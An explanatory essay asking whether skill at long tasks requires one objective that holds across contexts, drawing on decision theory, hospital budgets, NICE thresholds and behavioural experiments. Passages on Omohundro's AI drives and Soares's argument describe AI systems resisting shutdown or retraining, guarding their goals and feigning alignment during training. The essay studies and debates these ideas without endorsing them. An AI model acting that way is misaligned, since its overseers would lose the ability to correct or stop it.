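# Does long-horizon planning require one objective that holds in every context?

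## The claim and its three strengths

Long-horizon planning means choosing actions now to get a result many steps away. People do it when they raise children or run companies, and AI researchers want machines to do it well. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about outcomes, such as a person, a firm, a robot or a computer program. One idea from decision theory, the study of how an agent's choices should fit together, suggests that any agent good at long-horizon planning must judge everything it does by a single standard of value. Some writers on AI treat this as close to a law about capable minds. Others think it confuses doing one job consistently with always wanting the same thing.

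Suppose a county office has four years to build a road bridge. It must sink foundations, order steel, lay the deck and connect the roads on either bank. Each of these is a subgoal, a result the office pursues as a step towards a larger one, and all of them draw on the same budget. Along the way, a flood washes away the temporary dam, the steel supplier goes bankrupt, and in the third year the chief engineer retires. Each time, somebody has to find another way to build the same bridge.

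The office makes its choices in many contexts. A context is the situation, subtask, working session or prompt (the text a language model responds to) in which an agent chooses. On Monday, in a meeting about the foundations, the office pays $40,000 to finish them a day sooner. On Thursday, in a meeting about the deck, it turns down an offer to finish the deck a day sooner for $10,000. The deck crew starts when the foundation crew stops, so a day saved on either job opens the bridge a day earlier. If the office had turned down the first offer and accepted the second, the bridge would have opened on the same date and the office would have spent $30,000 less. The pair of decisions is a dominated choice, which means that an available alternative is better in some respect and worse in none. The mistake can't be seen from either decision alone, because a day could be worth $40,000 or could be worth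 less than $10,000, but not both.

The office lacks an exchange rate, the amount of one goal that an agent will give up for one more unit of another. At a rate of $25,000 a day, it would have refused Monday's offer and accepted Thursday's. At any rate below $10,000 it would have refused both, and at any rate above $40,000 it would have accepted both. No single rate would have led it to accept Monday's offer and refuse Thursday's.

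If the office extends this to everything it cares about, including the strength of the bridge and the safety of the crews, its exchange rates amount to a utility function. This is a rule that gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. With only cost and delay at stake, the rule could be

u = −(cost in dollars) − 25,000 × (days until opening).

The absolute size of the numbers means nothing: doubling them all, or adding a million to each, leaves every decision as it was. Where an action *a* could lead to several outcomes *o*, the agent weights each outcome's number by its probability and compares the sums:

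EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · u(o).

An agent's choices are coherent when one utility function and one set of probabilities would produce them all. Coherence in this sense is a property of the choices, so they can be coherent even if nobody has written the function down.

The best-known result here is the von Neumann–Morgenstern utility theorem, from the 1940s. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, roughly paraphrase it in *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of AI, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say that anything that pursues some outcomes over others either can be described in terms of beliefs and a utility function or is inefficient. Roughly, an inefficient agent wastes resources or passes up gains it could get without giving anything up.

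Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with Aesop's fox, who leaps for some grapes, misses, and decides they were sour. Suppose a rabbit then offers to fetch the grapes for a tiny fee and the fox refuses. The jump made sense only if he wanted the grapes, but in that case he should have paid the rabbit. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that no simple, time-independent utility function represents his behaviour. The conclusion depends on "time-independent", because a function that values grapes before the jump but not after it does fit his behaviour. More generally, if the function can depend on the context c as well as the outcome o, as in u(o, c), nearly any behaviour counts as coherent, so calling an agent coherent tells us almost nothing about it.

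The interesting claim is therefore about a context-invariant objective, a single standard of value that ranks fully described outcomes the same way in every context. Let u_c be the utility function that fits an agent's choices in context *c*. The objective is context-invariant if, for any contexts *c* and *d* and any outcomes *x* and *y*, u_c(x) > u_c(y) exactly when u_d(x) > u_d(y). For choices under risk, the agent must also weigh differences between outcomes the same way in both contexts, so u_d must equal k·u_c + m for some constants *k* > 0 and *m*. An engineer who chooses steel in one valley and concrete in the next may have the same objective in both, because building on different ground has different results.

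### Claims A, B and C

The idea that long tasks need one objective comes in three strengths.

- **A.** The process that completes a long task steers towards one outcome while the task lasts.
- **B.** Subgoals that share a resource need one exchange rate.
- **C.** The system has a standard of value that holds in all its tasks.

Claim A requires task-level coherence, which means that all the actions in one task serve the same outcome, regardless of who or what carries them out. The bridge example meets this requirement even though the chief engineer left before the end. Claim B is narrower, because it covers only subgoals that compete for something scarce, but it is also more exact, because it requires a rate as well as a direction. Claim C requires cross-task coherence, which means that the same system pursues the same ends in all its tasks.

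A contractor can build a bridge for one county, demolish a bridge for another, and run both jobs impeccably. This doesn't show whether the contractor applied the same standard to both. The contractor may have been after the fee each time, or may have taken the demolition at a loss as a favour to a friend, and would trade money against friendship differently next year.

Few people dispute the weak form of A. In the dialogue *Context-dependent consequentialism*, two people disagree about whether high capability brings a fixed goal, but both accept that a system that can complete a six-month machine-learning research project has to identify an objective, break it into parts, plan towards them and revise its plans as results come in. One of them holds that high capability implies long-term goals that stay stable when the context changes, and that goals which vary with the context do not survive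 the agent's own reflection. The other thinks capability implies only that a system *can* work towards goals, and that the context may determine which goals, if any, it works towards.

A stronger reading of A, that the system pursues its outcome by any means, is also disputed and is easy to adopt without noticing. The sceptic in *Context-dependent consequentialism* describes a program for which the project's success is a reason to pick one experiment over another, but not to break into a server for extra computing power, even though that would also help the project. The program's goal explains only some of its choices, but it still satisfies A as worded above because every action it takes serves the project.

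*Contra “Strong Coherence”* argues against a view close to claim C. The essay defines strong coherence as having immutable terminal goals (things an agent wants for their own sake and never revises) or, semi-formally, as choosing whatever action maximises the expected value of one fixed utility function over states of the world. It favours treating values as influences on decisions that particular contexts activate. A reader commenting on the essay takes a position between the two. In this reader's view, agents will tend to resolve the contradictions they notice among the things they currently care about, so that their concerns stop interfering with one another. They can do this without becoming maximisers of one global utility function, and may have reason not to become one if the change would go against their existing preferences. Someone who holds this view can accept A and much of B but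 still reject C.

So the live question is whether A and B support C.

### The resource argument and the persistence argument

Writers seldom lay the case out step by step. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, is an exception. It reconstructs an older argument as numbered premises without endorsing it. That argument starts with the advice to put consistent numerical values on whatever one cares about and maximise their expected sum, and it can continue to the danger of highly intelligent agents with goals. The two arguments below stop earlier, at claim C, and their premises come from several sources.

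The resource argument takes its core from Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

1. A long task has several subgoals that draw on the same limited resources.
2. Whatever the agent spends on one subgoal, it cannot spend on another.
3. If the agent trades at different rates in different subtasks, it could rearrange its spending and get more of something it wants without losing anything else it wants.
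4. Highly capable agents do not leave such gains lying about for long.
5. So a highly capable agent's choices within a task fit one exchange rate. (This is B.)
6. An agent's separate tasks also share resources, such as its time, money or computing power.
7. So its choices fit one set of exchange rates across all its tasks, and one utility function describes them. (This is C.)

*AGI-08 Talk* (2009), by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, supports premise 4. Omohundro pointed out that competitors have a reason to find an agent's irrationalities and use them to take its money, and that natural selection works on animals in a similar way. These pressures act only on weaknesses that somebody is currently exploiting. He argued that a machine able to inspect and rewrite itself would remove every irrationality it could find, as long as the repair didn't take too many resources. The talk also bears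 on the step to premise 6. Omohundro imagines a chess-playing robot whose owners also want it to play checkers, so it has to weigh one game against the other before it acts. He says that irrationality in the whole often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational on their own terms. This is a fair description of the county's Monday and Thursday meetings.

The persistence argument begins with surprises and does not rely on budgets. Its first three steps follow Soares's *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*.

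1. A long task in the real world throws up obstacles that nobody can list beforehand, so no plan fixed at the start will see it through.
2. An agent that took up a new target after each obstacle would rarely reach the one it set out for.
3. So an agent that reliably completes long tasks keeps turning back towards one target, whatever gets in its way. (This is A.)
4. The habits that make this possible, such as noticing what one doesn't know and going to find it out, are general. An agent acquires them by using them in a great many different contexts.
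5. To an agent with such habits, a change of context is one more surprise, and it steers through that as it steers through the others.
6. So its target survives changes of context, and the agent has one standard of value in all its tasks. (This is C.)

The word "wanting" often appears in step 3, where it means less than it seems to. If Anyone Builds It's *Resources for Chapter 3* uses it only to describe behaviour. The system steers reliably towards certain outcomes, anticipates obstacles and adapts as circumstances change, whether or not it has anything like a human feeling of desire. Step 4 draws on *Context-dependent consequentialism*, where the defender of stable goals argues that a system able to do original research must have learned these habits well enough for them to work nearly everywhere. Step 5 argues from these general habits to a lasting target.

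### What depends on claim C

The people who raised these arguments were mostly worried about machines that resist control. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect their utility functions from modification, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. His example is a chess robot that resists being switched off because it could then no longer play chess. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that the robot could use computing power, as well as money to buy chess books and hire tutors. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares restate the worry as one about side effects, where a system with harmless goals may do a good deal of harm while gathering the means to achieve them.

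People often assume Claim C here without saying so. Suppose an engineer reaches for the chess robot's switch between games. The prediction that the robot will resist holds only if it ranks outcomes by how much chess they contain even when nobody has asked it to play. If its concern for chess governs only its moves at the board, that concern gives it no reason to resist. Likewise, retraining the robot to play checkers threatens its objective only if the objective covers what happens during training.

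*Contra "Strong Coherence"* says that giving up strong coherence would mean rethinking instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek the same means to them, such as money and survival. It also says that deceptive alignment, in which a system in training pretends to agree with its trainers so that they won't change its real goal, depends on strong coherence. Some readers answered that a system with shifting values might still build a successor with fixed ones, or rewrite itself into one. If they are right, C could be false of a system now but true of its successor or rewritten self. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares similarly expect that a trained reluctance to try too hard would not last in a very capable system that reflects on and modifies itself, because an unlimited drive towards an outcome is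 simpler and more stable than a limited one.

Some of these predictions don't need C. A system given a new goal each morning would still find money useful that day, and it might object to being interrupted if the task were long enough. C gives a system the same ends in every session, and so a reason to save today's resources for tomorrow's task, to help copies of itself at work elsewhere, and to guard its goal against retraining. Without C, the people in charge can redirect the system by giving it a different task.

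### Three questions for each case

The common standard can come from an agent's internal ranking of outcomes, but other sources can also supply it and keep a project on course when no such agent is present. For the county, it could come from the chief engineer's judgement, a written plan, or a finance department rule that a day is worth $25,000. It could even come from the river, if the flood season sets a deadline that every crew has to meet.

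The $25,000 rule may cover one budget for one year, the whole bridge, or everything the county builds. Claim B can be true of the one-year budget while Claim C is false of everything the county builds, and findings from one project are weak evidence about the next unless something connects the two.

In the bridge example, the lack of a single objective costs $30,000 for that pair of decisions. Elsewhere it may leave a task unfinished or have no effect that anyone would notice. Whether it is worth fixing also depends on the cost of the fix. If bringing both crews under one rate took $50,000 worth of meetings, the office would do better to accept the waste.

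## A hospital budget: why shared resources seem to need one exchange rate

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky illustrates the resource argument with an imaginary hospital administrator, Robert, who has $100 million and many ways to spend it. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three lives. A liver transplant for five-year-old Johnny costs $1 million and will save one. Training nurses in hygiene for one common procedure costs $10,000 and will save about a hundred. Robert wants to save as many lives as he can, counts every life equally and doesn't care about money.

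Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and leaves ten dialysis machines off his order. The machines would have cost the same million dollars and saved thirty people, so he could have saved more lives for the same money by swapping the transplant for them. Swaps like this remain available unless some price per life, say $500,000, separates what he bought from what he refused. He doesn't need to have a price in mind. If he takes every option below $500,000 a life, refuses every option above $600,000, and has none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his behaviour equally well.

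The rule of one price holds exactly only for options that are small compared with the budget. Robert can't afford a $200 million programme that saves 100,000 people, although it costs only $2,000 per life saved. If he has $4 million left, he may have to choose a programme that saves eight people because one that saves fifteen costs $5 million.

Yudkowsky took Robert from a psychology experiment, and reports that most of the subjects were angry with him for even considering the question. Their outrage varied with the choice Robert faced, what he decided and how long he thought about it. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) gave 228 people one of eight versions of the story and measured their outrage on a scale from 1 to 7. Outrage averaged 5.41 when Robert spent the million dollars on other hospital needs and 2.45 when he saved Johnny, though saving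 Johnny caused more outrage if he had thought long and hard first. In versions where Robert had one liver and two dying boys, outrage was moderate whichever boy he saved, and people thought better of him for taking his time.

People were angriest when Robert put the hospital's other needs ahead of the child, Johnny, and felt little anger when he paid for the transplant. But if the alternative to the transplant was buying dialysis machines, Robert was choosing between Johnny and other patients, who go unnamed in the story. A hospital that refuses on principle to compare lives with dollars still has to spend its budget on something, and the refusal makes waste harder to notice.

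### The shadow price

The result is easier to prove when the agent can spend any amount on anything. Let *x_cg* be the amount it spends on goal *g* in context *c*, and let *f_cg* be the function that gives how much of the goal this spending produces. The agent gives each goal a weight *w_g* and has *R* units of the resource in all. It chooses the amounts that maximise

V = Σ_c Σ_g w_g · f_cg(x_cg), subject to Σ_c Σ_g x_cg = R.

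Assume that returns diminish, so each extra unit of spending on a goal in a context adds less than the one before. (Mathematicians call such functions concave.) The standard method is to add the budget to the sum with a multiplier λ:

L = Σ_c Σ_g w_g · f_cg(x_cg) + λ · (R − Σ_c Σ_g x_cg).

Setting the derivative with respect to each *x_cg* to zero gives

w_g · f′_cg(x_cg) = λ

for every use that receives some of the resource. Where the agent does best to spend nothing, the left side is at most λ.

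The left side is the value of the last unit spent on that use. If the last dollar in one ward were worth 5 and the last dollar in another were worth 3, moving a dollar from the second ward to the first would gain about 2. Such moves add value until the last dollar is worth the same in every ward. That common value, λ, is the shadow price of the resource, the value of having one more unit of it. At Robert's price, the shadow price of a dollar is 1/500,000 of a life.

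Now take two goals, *g* and *h*, that both receive money in the same context. Dividing one equation by the other gives

f′_ch(x_ch) / f′_cg(x_cg) = w_g / w_h.

The left side is the exchange rate, in units of *h* for one more unit of *g*. The right side doesn't depend on the context, so the rate must be the same in all of them. This remains true if each context has its own fixed budget, because the shadow price may then differ between contexts but still cancels out of the division.

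The weights were an assumption in the derivation, but they follow from the resource argument if returns diminish. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no goal can gain without another losing. On a graph of all the combinations of two goals that the budget can produce, diminishing returns make the outer edge bulge outwards. At any efficient point on that edge, a straight line can touch the region without cutting into it, and the line's slope gives the weights. With more goals, a flat surface takes the place of the line. An agent that chooses an efficient outcome therefore spends as if it were maximising a weighted sum of the goals.

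### Two splits of ten

Suppose an agent divides 10 units between goals A and B in each of two contexts. Spending *x* units on a goal yields ln *x*, the natural logarithm, so returns diminish. The agent gives 7 units to A and 3 to B in the first context, and 3 to A and 7 to B in the second.

Each split is the best under some weighting. With weights of 0.7 on A and 0.3 on B, the best split of 10 is 7 and 3, and with the weights reversed it is 3 and 7. The problem appears when the results are added up.

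| Split in first context (A/B) | Split in second context (A/B) | Total for A | Total for B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7/3 | 3/7 | ln 21 ≈ 3.04 | ln 21 ≈ 3.04 |
| 5/5 | 5/5 | ln 25 ≈ 3.22 | ln 25 ≈ 3.22 |
| 7/3 | 7/3 | ln 49 ≈ 3.89 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 |
| 3/7 | 3/7 | ln 9 ≈ 2.20 | ln 49 ≈ 3.89 |

Splitting resources evenly in both contexts achieves more of both goals than the policy that changes with the context, so the changing policy is dominated. At the margin, the agent gives up 7/3 units of B for a unit of A in the first context, but only 3/7 of a unit in the second. An even split could match the results in the top row with about 9.17 units in each context, so the inconsistent agent wastes about 8% of its resources.

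The same thing happens with any two different splits. If the agent gives *a* units to A in the first context and *b* in the second, A gets ln(*ab*) and B gets ln((10 − *a*)(10 − *b*)). B's product equals 100 − 10(*a* + *b*) + *ab*. So if the total spent on A stays fixed, both goals do better as *ab* grows, and *ab* is largest when *a* and *b* are equal.

This argument does not determine what the split should be. The bottom three rows of the table are all efficient, and an agent that cares much more about A than about B has no reason to prefer the even split. Yudkowsky makes the same point about Robert, who might value one ten-year-old as much as five seventy-year-olds. Robert would then no longer be saving as many lives as possible, but he would still be wasting lives if he gave up eight old people to save two children in one decision and gave up one child to save two old people in another.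 In Yudkowsky's fruit example of this waste, Alice starts with eight apples and an orange, trades the apples for two oranges, then sells one orange for two apples and another for three. She ends with five apples and an orange, three apples fewer than she started with.

The example relies on three assumptions. First, results in both contexts must count towards the same goals. If the agent cares separately about A in the first context and A in the second, it has four goals, and the even split is worse for two of them. Second, the agent must be able to coordinate its choices. Two ward managers with 10 units each can keep separate budgets, but they must agree on an exchange rate. Third, the agent must know its options. Robert makes no mistake if he spends his budget in January and misses a cheap vaccine that unexpectedly comes on sale in June.

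The argument also requires diminishing returns. If spending *x* yielded *x*² instead, the 7/3 and 3/7 splits would give each goal 49 + 9 = 58, while the even splits would give each only 50. Putting everything into A in one context and everything into B in the other would be better still, giving each goal 100. An agent with equal, unchanging weights could do this, since no other division gives it a higher weighted sum. Uneven spending is therefore not by itself a sign of changing values.

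### Lives saved in America and England

American spending on safety is very different from a budget Robert would plan carefully. In *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) gathered published cost estimates for 587 ways of preventing early death in the United States and converted them to dollars per year of life saved. Some saved more money than they cost, while the most expensive cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median cost was $19,000 for medical treatments, $48,000 for measures against injuries, and $2.8 million for controls on toxic substances. In a popular version for the NCPA, an American free-market think tank, Tengs compared heart transplants, at $158,000 per year of life saved, with controls on radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, at $5.4 million.

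Tengs and John Graham, who had worked on the same project, estimated in 1996 that the same money spent on the most cost-effective programmes could save about 60,000 more lives a year. That figure has caused a long dispute. Heinzerling, in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions*, accuses Graham of encouraging people to read it as the number of Americans killed by federal regulation every year. She also objects that the research rests on controversial moral judgements about whose life is worth saving. Counting years of life rather than lives, for instance, favours saving a child over a pensioner.

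Another difficulty for the resource argument is that no single agent made these decisions. Regulators, hospitals and factory owners made them with different money. If a regulator drops an emissions rule, the factory keeps the savings instead of sending them to a dialysis clinic. The spread suggests that the country as a whole could save more lives with what it spends, but it is much weaker evidence that any one decision-maker was inconsistent.

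England has deliberately set a common rate. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends which new treatments the National Health Service (NHS) should pay for. It measures their benefits in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how well, so that a year in full health counts as one. NICE's standard threshold for new medicines is now £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY, up from £20,000 to £30,000. The change, in April 2026, was the first in 20 years, according to OHE's *NICE’s new cost-effectiveness threshold*. NICE does turn down good drugs on this basis. In September 2026, its draft guidance accepted that a twice-yearly injection prevents HIV better than daily tablets but found that it wasn't a cost-effective use of NHS money, as Bone (2026) reported in *NICE rejects long-acting HIV prevention treatment lenacapavir for NHS use*.

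NICE makes an exception for treatments of ultra-rare diseases, where it uses a threshold of £100,000 to £300,000. It also allows prices about 10% higher on average for treatments that can cure, and higher prices where a disease involves serious health inequalities. These exceptions needn't be mistakes. If the public cares more about a year of health for someone whose disease few companies will study, that year is a different good with its own price, as a child's life may be for Robert. But almost any inconsistency can be excused this way, so the excuse is good only if people would still defend the difference after seeing what must be given up for it.

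A shared rate can also be too high. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites an estimate that the NHS spends £12,936 to produce one more QALY through its existing services, and adds that the health department uses £15,000 in its impact assessments. If the first estimate is right, paying £25,000 for a QALY from a new drug means giving up nearly two QALYs elsewhere.

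Naci, Murphy and colleagues estimated the effect of this over two decades in *Population-health impact of new drugs*. The drugs that NICE recommended between 2000 and 2020 produced about 3.8 million QALYs for an extra £75.1 billion, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Approval of new NHS drugs results in population health ‘trade-offs’*. The study estimated that existing NHS services could have produced 5 million QALYs with the same money. Applying one threshold to every new drug can't prevent that loss, because it comes from the difference between how much health the drugs and the rest of the health service produce for the same money. The government is also paying for more than health. When NICE announced the new thresholds, it said they were also meant to support the life sciences industry and the wider economy.

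### One sheet of paper, two decisions

A person making two small decisions has fewer excuses for inconsistency than a large institution does. In *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009) repeated an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981. Each participant made two choices and knew that both would count.

- Choose between (A) a sure gain of £2.40 and (B) a 25% chance of gaining £10.
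- Choose between (C) a sure loss of £7.50 and (D) a 75% chance of losing £10.

Many people like A, because it is safe, and D, because it offers a chance of losing nothing. Together these give a 25% chance of gaining £2.40 and a 75% chance of losing £7.60. B and C together give a 25% chance of gaining £2.50 and a 75% chance of losing £7.50, which is the same gamble with ten pence added to every result. Anyone who prefers more money to less should therefore prefer B and C, whatever they feel about risk.

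Rabin and Weizsäcker found that 28% of 53 participants chose A and D when real money was at stake. The figure was 54% with imaginary stakes a hundred times larger, and 66% in a survey of the American public that also used large imaginary stakes. The researchers then showed other people the four combinations with the totals already worked out. Nobody in the laboratory chose A and D, and only 6% of the survey sample did. People could see the better option once someone combined the two decisions for them. But in another pair of choices, 29% still picked the dominated combination when they saw the totals, and the researchers say they have no good explanation.

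They also proved that the trap is general. A person's risk premium for a gamble is its average payoff minus the sure sum she would accept in its place. Suppose that adding a fixed sum to every result of some gamble changes her risk premium by more than δ. If she judges each decision separately, some pair of independent two-way choices will lead her to a combination dominated by δ. In the experiment, D is B with £10 taken off every result. Someone who chooses A over B gives up ten pence of average payoff to avoid a risk, but when she chooses D over C, she accepts the same risk even though avoiding it would not lower her average payoff. Only people whose risk premiums never change when a fixed sum is added are safe from the trap, and economists widely agree that this is a poor description of most people.

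The person in the theorem applies the same ranking of gains and losses to each of her decisions, but she still wastes money because she never applies it to their combined result. Using the same standard in every context is therefore not enough to prevent waste. Someone also has to add up the results and apply the standard to the total.

### Gaps in the ranking

The resource argument ends with a utility function, which ranks every pair of outcomes. The philosopher Elliott Thornley denies that avoiding waste requires such a ranking. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), he examines the theorems that writers on AI usually cite and finds that none of them proves what those writers need. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for example, proves that an agent's preferences fit a utility function if and only if they satisfy four axioms. Neither waste nor dominated choices appear in the theorem,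 so showing that only wasteful agents lack a utility function requires a separate argument for the axioms.

Thornley's main target is the axiom of completeness, which says that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. He points out a third possibility, which he calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will take whichever one gains an extra dollar. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may have no preference, and may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. No utility function can represent this gap, because it would have to give the egg and the album equal numbers, and the extra dollar would then make the egg preferable.

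The usual argument against gaps is a money pump, a series of offers that leaves the agent worse off by its own preferences. This person is first offered the egg and a dollar. She doesn't prefer that to the album, so she may turn it down and then choose between the album and the egg alone. She doesn't prefer the album to the egg, so she may take the egg. She then has only the egg, when she could have had the egg and a dollar.

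She may do this, but her preferences don't require her to. Thornley suggests that she never choose anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Having refused the egg with the dollar, she rules out the egg alone and takes the album, which doesn't go against her preferences. Thornley proves that this policy never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive (if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z), it knows what offers are coming and it can look ahead. Such an agent goes on to the second choice only if something there is no worse than what it is giving up, so the policy always leaves it an option to take.

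In the example with two splits of ten, suppose the agent has no settled ranking between goals A and B, except that it always prefers more of both. In the first context it picks 7 and 3 more or less at random. If it picks anything else in the second context, its totals will be worse for both goals than totals it could have had, which Thornley's policy forbids. So it must repeat its first split. Within this pair of choices the agent behaves as if it had an exchange rate, though it is relying only on its memory of what it turned down. In a new pair of choices whose results don't add to these, it could start with 4 and 6. The objection doesn't refute Claim B, but the agent still has no ranking that it carries from one budget to the next.

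Some critics reply that the policy is irrational. By the second choice the egg with the dollar is no longer available, and they see no reason why it should still affect what the agent does. This objection is serious if the question is what a perfectly rational agent ought to do. But Thornley is asking what capable machines will do, and a machine that avoids losing money by remembering its refusals has an obvious reason to keep remembering them. Others reply that agents with gaps in their preferences will tend to make commitments that fill them in. Some will, but there are other ways to avoid the loss, and filling in every gap takes a great deal of thought because everything has to be compared with everything else. A third reply is that a machine could have plenty of gaps and still be coherent enough to pursue a dangerous goal. This seems right, but accepting it means giving up the claim that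 capability requires a complete ranking.

### Pressure without necessity

Katja Grace, whose AI Impacts essay sets out the older argument in numbered steps, thinks losses of this kind matter even if they prove nothing, because someone has a reason to remove them. The agent or its makers may correct its preferences, or more consistent competitors may push it aside. Each of these makes consistent behaviour more likely but not certain.

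One of Grace's examples is an assistant program that buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership for the morning classes, then takes $1 off by agreeing to evening-only visits. The owner now pays $6 for a membership without morning classes. Grace argues that the program's actual preferences are what matter, even though one could invent a strange utility function that favours exactly this series of purchases. If the program wants its owner to have both money and a good membership, but weighs them differently at each step, it has a reason to change.

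She doesn't claim to know how strong the pressure is. Humans haven't become coherent in hundreds of thousands of years. The two splits suggest one reason the pressure might fade before an agent is fully coherent. Splits of 7/3 and 3/7 waste about 8% of the agent's resources, 6/4 and 4/6 waste 2%, and 5.5/4.5 and 4.5/5.5 waste 0.5%. Halving the disagreement cuts the loss to about a quarter, so if checking its own consistency uses any resources, the agent will at some point do better to stop checking.

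Grace also describes a case in which the agent is under no such pressure. An agent that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on every other day isn't incoherent, because a ball on Tuesday may be a different thing to it. Its owner may still want to change it. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball, and the agent then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money. Here the pressure to value balls the same way every day comes from the owner's goals.

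Economists have a test for whether a set of spending decisions fits one standard. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes using it on language models. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another shows that she likes the first at least as much. Afriat's theorem says that her purchases fit some utility function if and only if no chain of these comparisons ranks a basket A at least as high as a basket B that she bought when A was strictly cheaper. Many different utility functions will usually fit the same purchases, so passing the test doesn't show what she wants.

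Andrews suggests giving the model one role for each batch of questions and testing it within that role, because it isn't clear that its answers should agree across roles. Earlier work that he reviews found that GPT-3.5, an older model, averaged above 0.997 out of 1 on a measure of consistency in each of four areas, including risk and food. Those tests used only two goods at a time and fairly few budgets. Even perfect scores on food and risk would not show whether one standard governs both.

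That is the gap between claims B and C, and the resource argument's sixth premise, that an agent's separate tasks also share resources, is meant to close it. But sharing matters less than it seems. In the two splits of ten, no resources passed between the contexts, and the agent still lost, because the results of both counted towards the same goals. Conversely, suppose a contractor has one bank account and two jobs, and doesn't weigh the success of one against the success of the other. Every dollar she spends on the bridge is a dollar less for the demolition. But as long as she wastes nothing within either job, no division of the money is dominated, because any other division would be better for one job and worse for the other. Even a common price for her time would prove little, since parties with quite different aims can trade at one price.

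An agent therefore loses by using different exchange rates in different tasks only if it already counts the tasks' results towards the same goals. Claim C is already largely true of such an agent, independently of the argument. Any other agent loses nothing that it wanted, though its owner may lose something the owner wanted.

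## A long project full of surprises: why staying on course seems to need one goal

An agent with unlimited money could still fail at a long project by losing track of what the project was for. The persistence argument starts from this kind of failure. Soares made the argument in November 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, when AI systems were bad at long tasks. His examples were large engineering projects of a new kind and long series of books with lots of foreshadowing. The same systems didn't seem to want anything very much. Some people found this reassuring and asked when those who had predicted goal-seeking machines would change their minds. Soares answered that being bad at long tasks and not seeming to want much are more or less the same fact. He wrote that it would be a contradiction, or at least extremely surprising, if AI got good at such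 projects without behaving more as if it wanted things.

A team building the first fusion power station can't plan beforehand for every result it might get. If it expects to run 20 experiments with three possible outcomes each, a plan that covered every sequence of results would have 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. In many of those branches, the team would have to rethink the physics to explain results it will never see. It takes much less work to have somebody think about the results as they arrive. But she then has no plan to follow, so she needs to know what the work is for in order to decide what to do next.

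Even a slight tendency to change targets adds up over a long project. Suppose that each obstacle has a chance *q* of sending the agent after something else for good. After *n* obstacles, the chance that it is still on course is

(1 − q)ⁿ.

If *q* is 10%, an agent that meets 20 obstacles has a 12% chance of still being on course at the end. If *q* is 1%, the chance is 82%. Longer projects meet more obstacles, so an agent needs a smaller *q* to have the same chance of staying on course.

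A novelist has the same problem. She hints in the first volume that the hero's brother will betray him, and plans the betrayal for the fifth. Then her publisher cuts the series to four volumes, and readers come to love the brother. Her hint will count as foreshadowing only if she finds another way to bring about the betrayal.

### Wanting, judged from the outside

Soares says an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many different starting points and despite many different obstacles. We might start to say that a blender wants to blend apples if it spat out its oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. This kind of wanting comes in degrees, and Soares calls its connection with long tasks almost tautological.

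The definition leaves open which obstacles count. Soares grants that a chess program wants to win in this sense, because it reaches checkmate whatever moves its opponent makes. But if the opponent tips over the board, or stops moving the program's pieces for it, the program does nothing. So it wants to win only if legal moves are the only obstacles that count. An agent building a power station also has to cope with obstacles such as cracked alloys and bankrupt suppliers. For Claim C, the obstacles must also include a change of job.

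Soares also claims, with even less argument by his own account, that the target an AI pursues may not be the one its makers trained it on or asked for. He compares this to evolution, which favoured people who left many descendants but produced people who wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. When people invented birth control, it became clear that they had never been aiming at descendants. Soares expects a trained AI to end up with a similar mix of targets that went together with success in training. It would still be good at getting round obstacles, and it would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

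The comparison makes it harder to argue from the essay to Claim C. People have carried out very long projects with this mix of wants, sometimes only because they had promised to, and the wants haven't merged into one. A later review of the essay points out that an AI could likewise want both to finish its project and to act with integrity, and integrity could take priority whenever the two conflict. Such an AI would find a way round the bankrupt supplier and still let people switch it off.

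### Asking again at every step

Critics answered that foreshadowing is easier than it looks. A writer can decide what will happen, write it down, and consult her notes as she writes the books. An AI can do the same, and the notes alone will keep the series on course. If the publisher cuts a volume, somebody can show the AI the notes and ask for the best way to reach the betrayal in four volumes.

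The same critics drew a broader distinction between wanting a result and being good at saying how to get it. If a capable system is asked which action would do most to bring about X, it will give a good answer that allows for the obstacles. If it is asked about Y instead, it will answer that well too, without trying to steer the conversation back to X. If someone repeats the question about X after every surprise and carries out the answers, X will probably come about, even if it takes months. The whole arrangement then wants X by Soares's definition, but anyone who can change the question can change what it wants.

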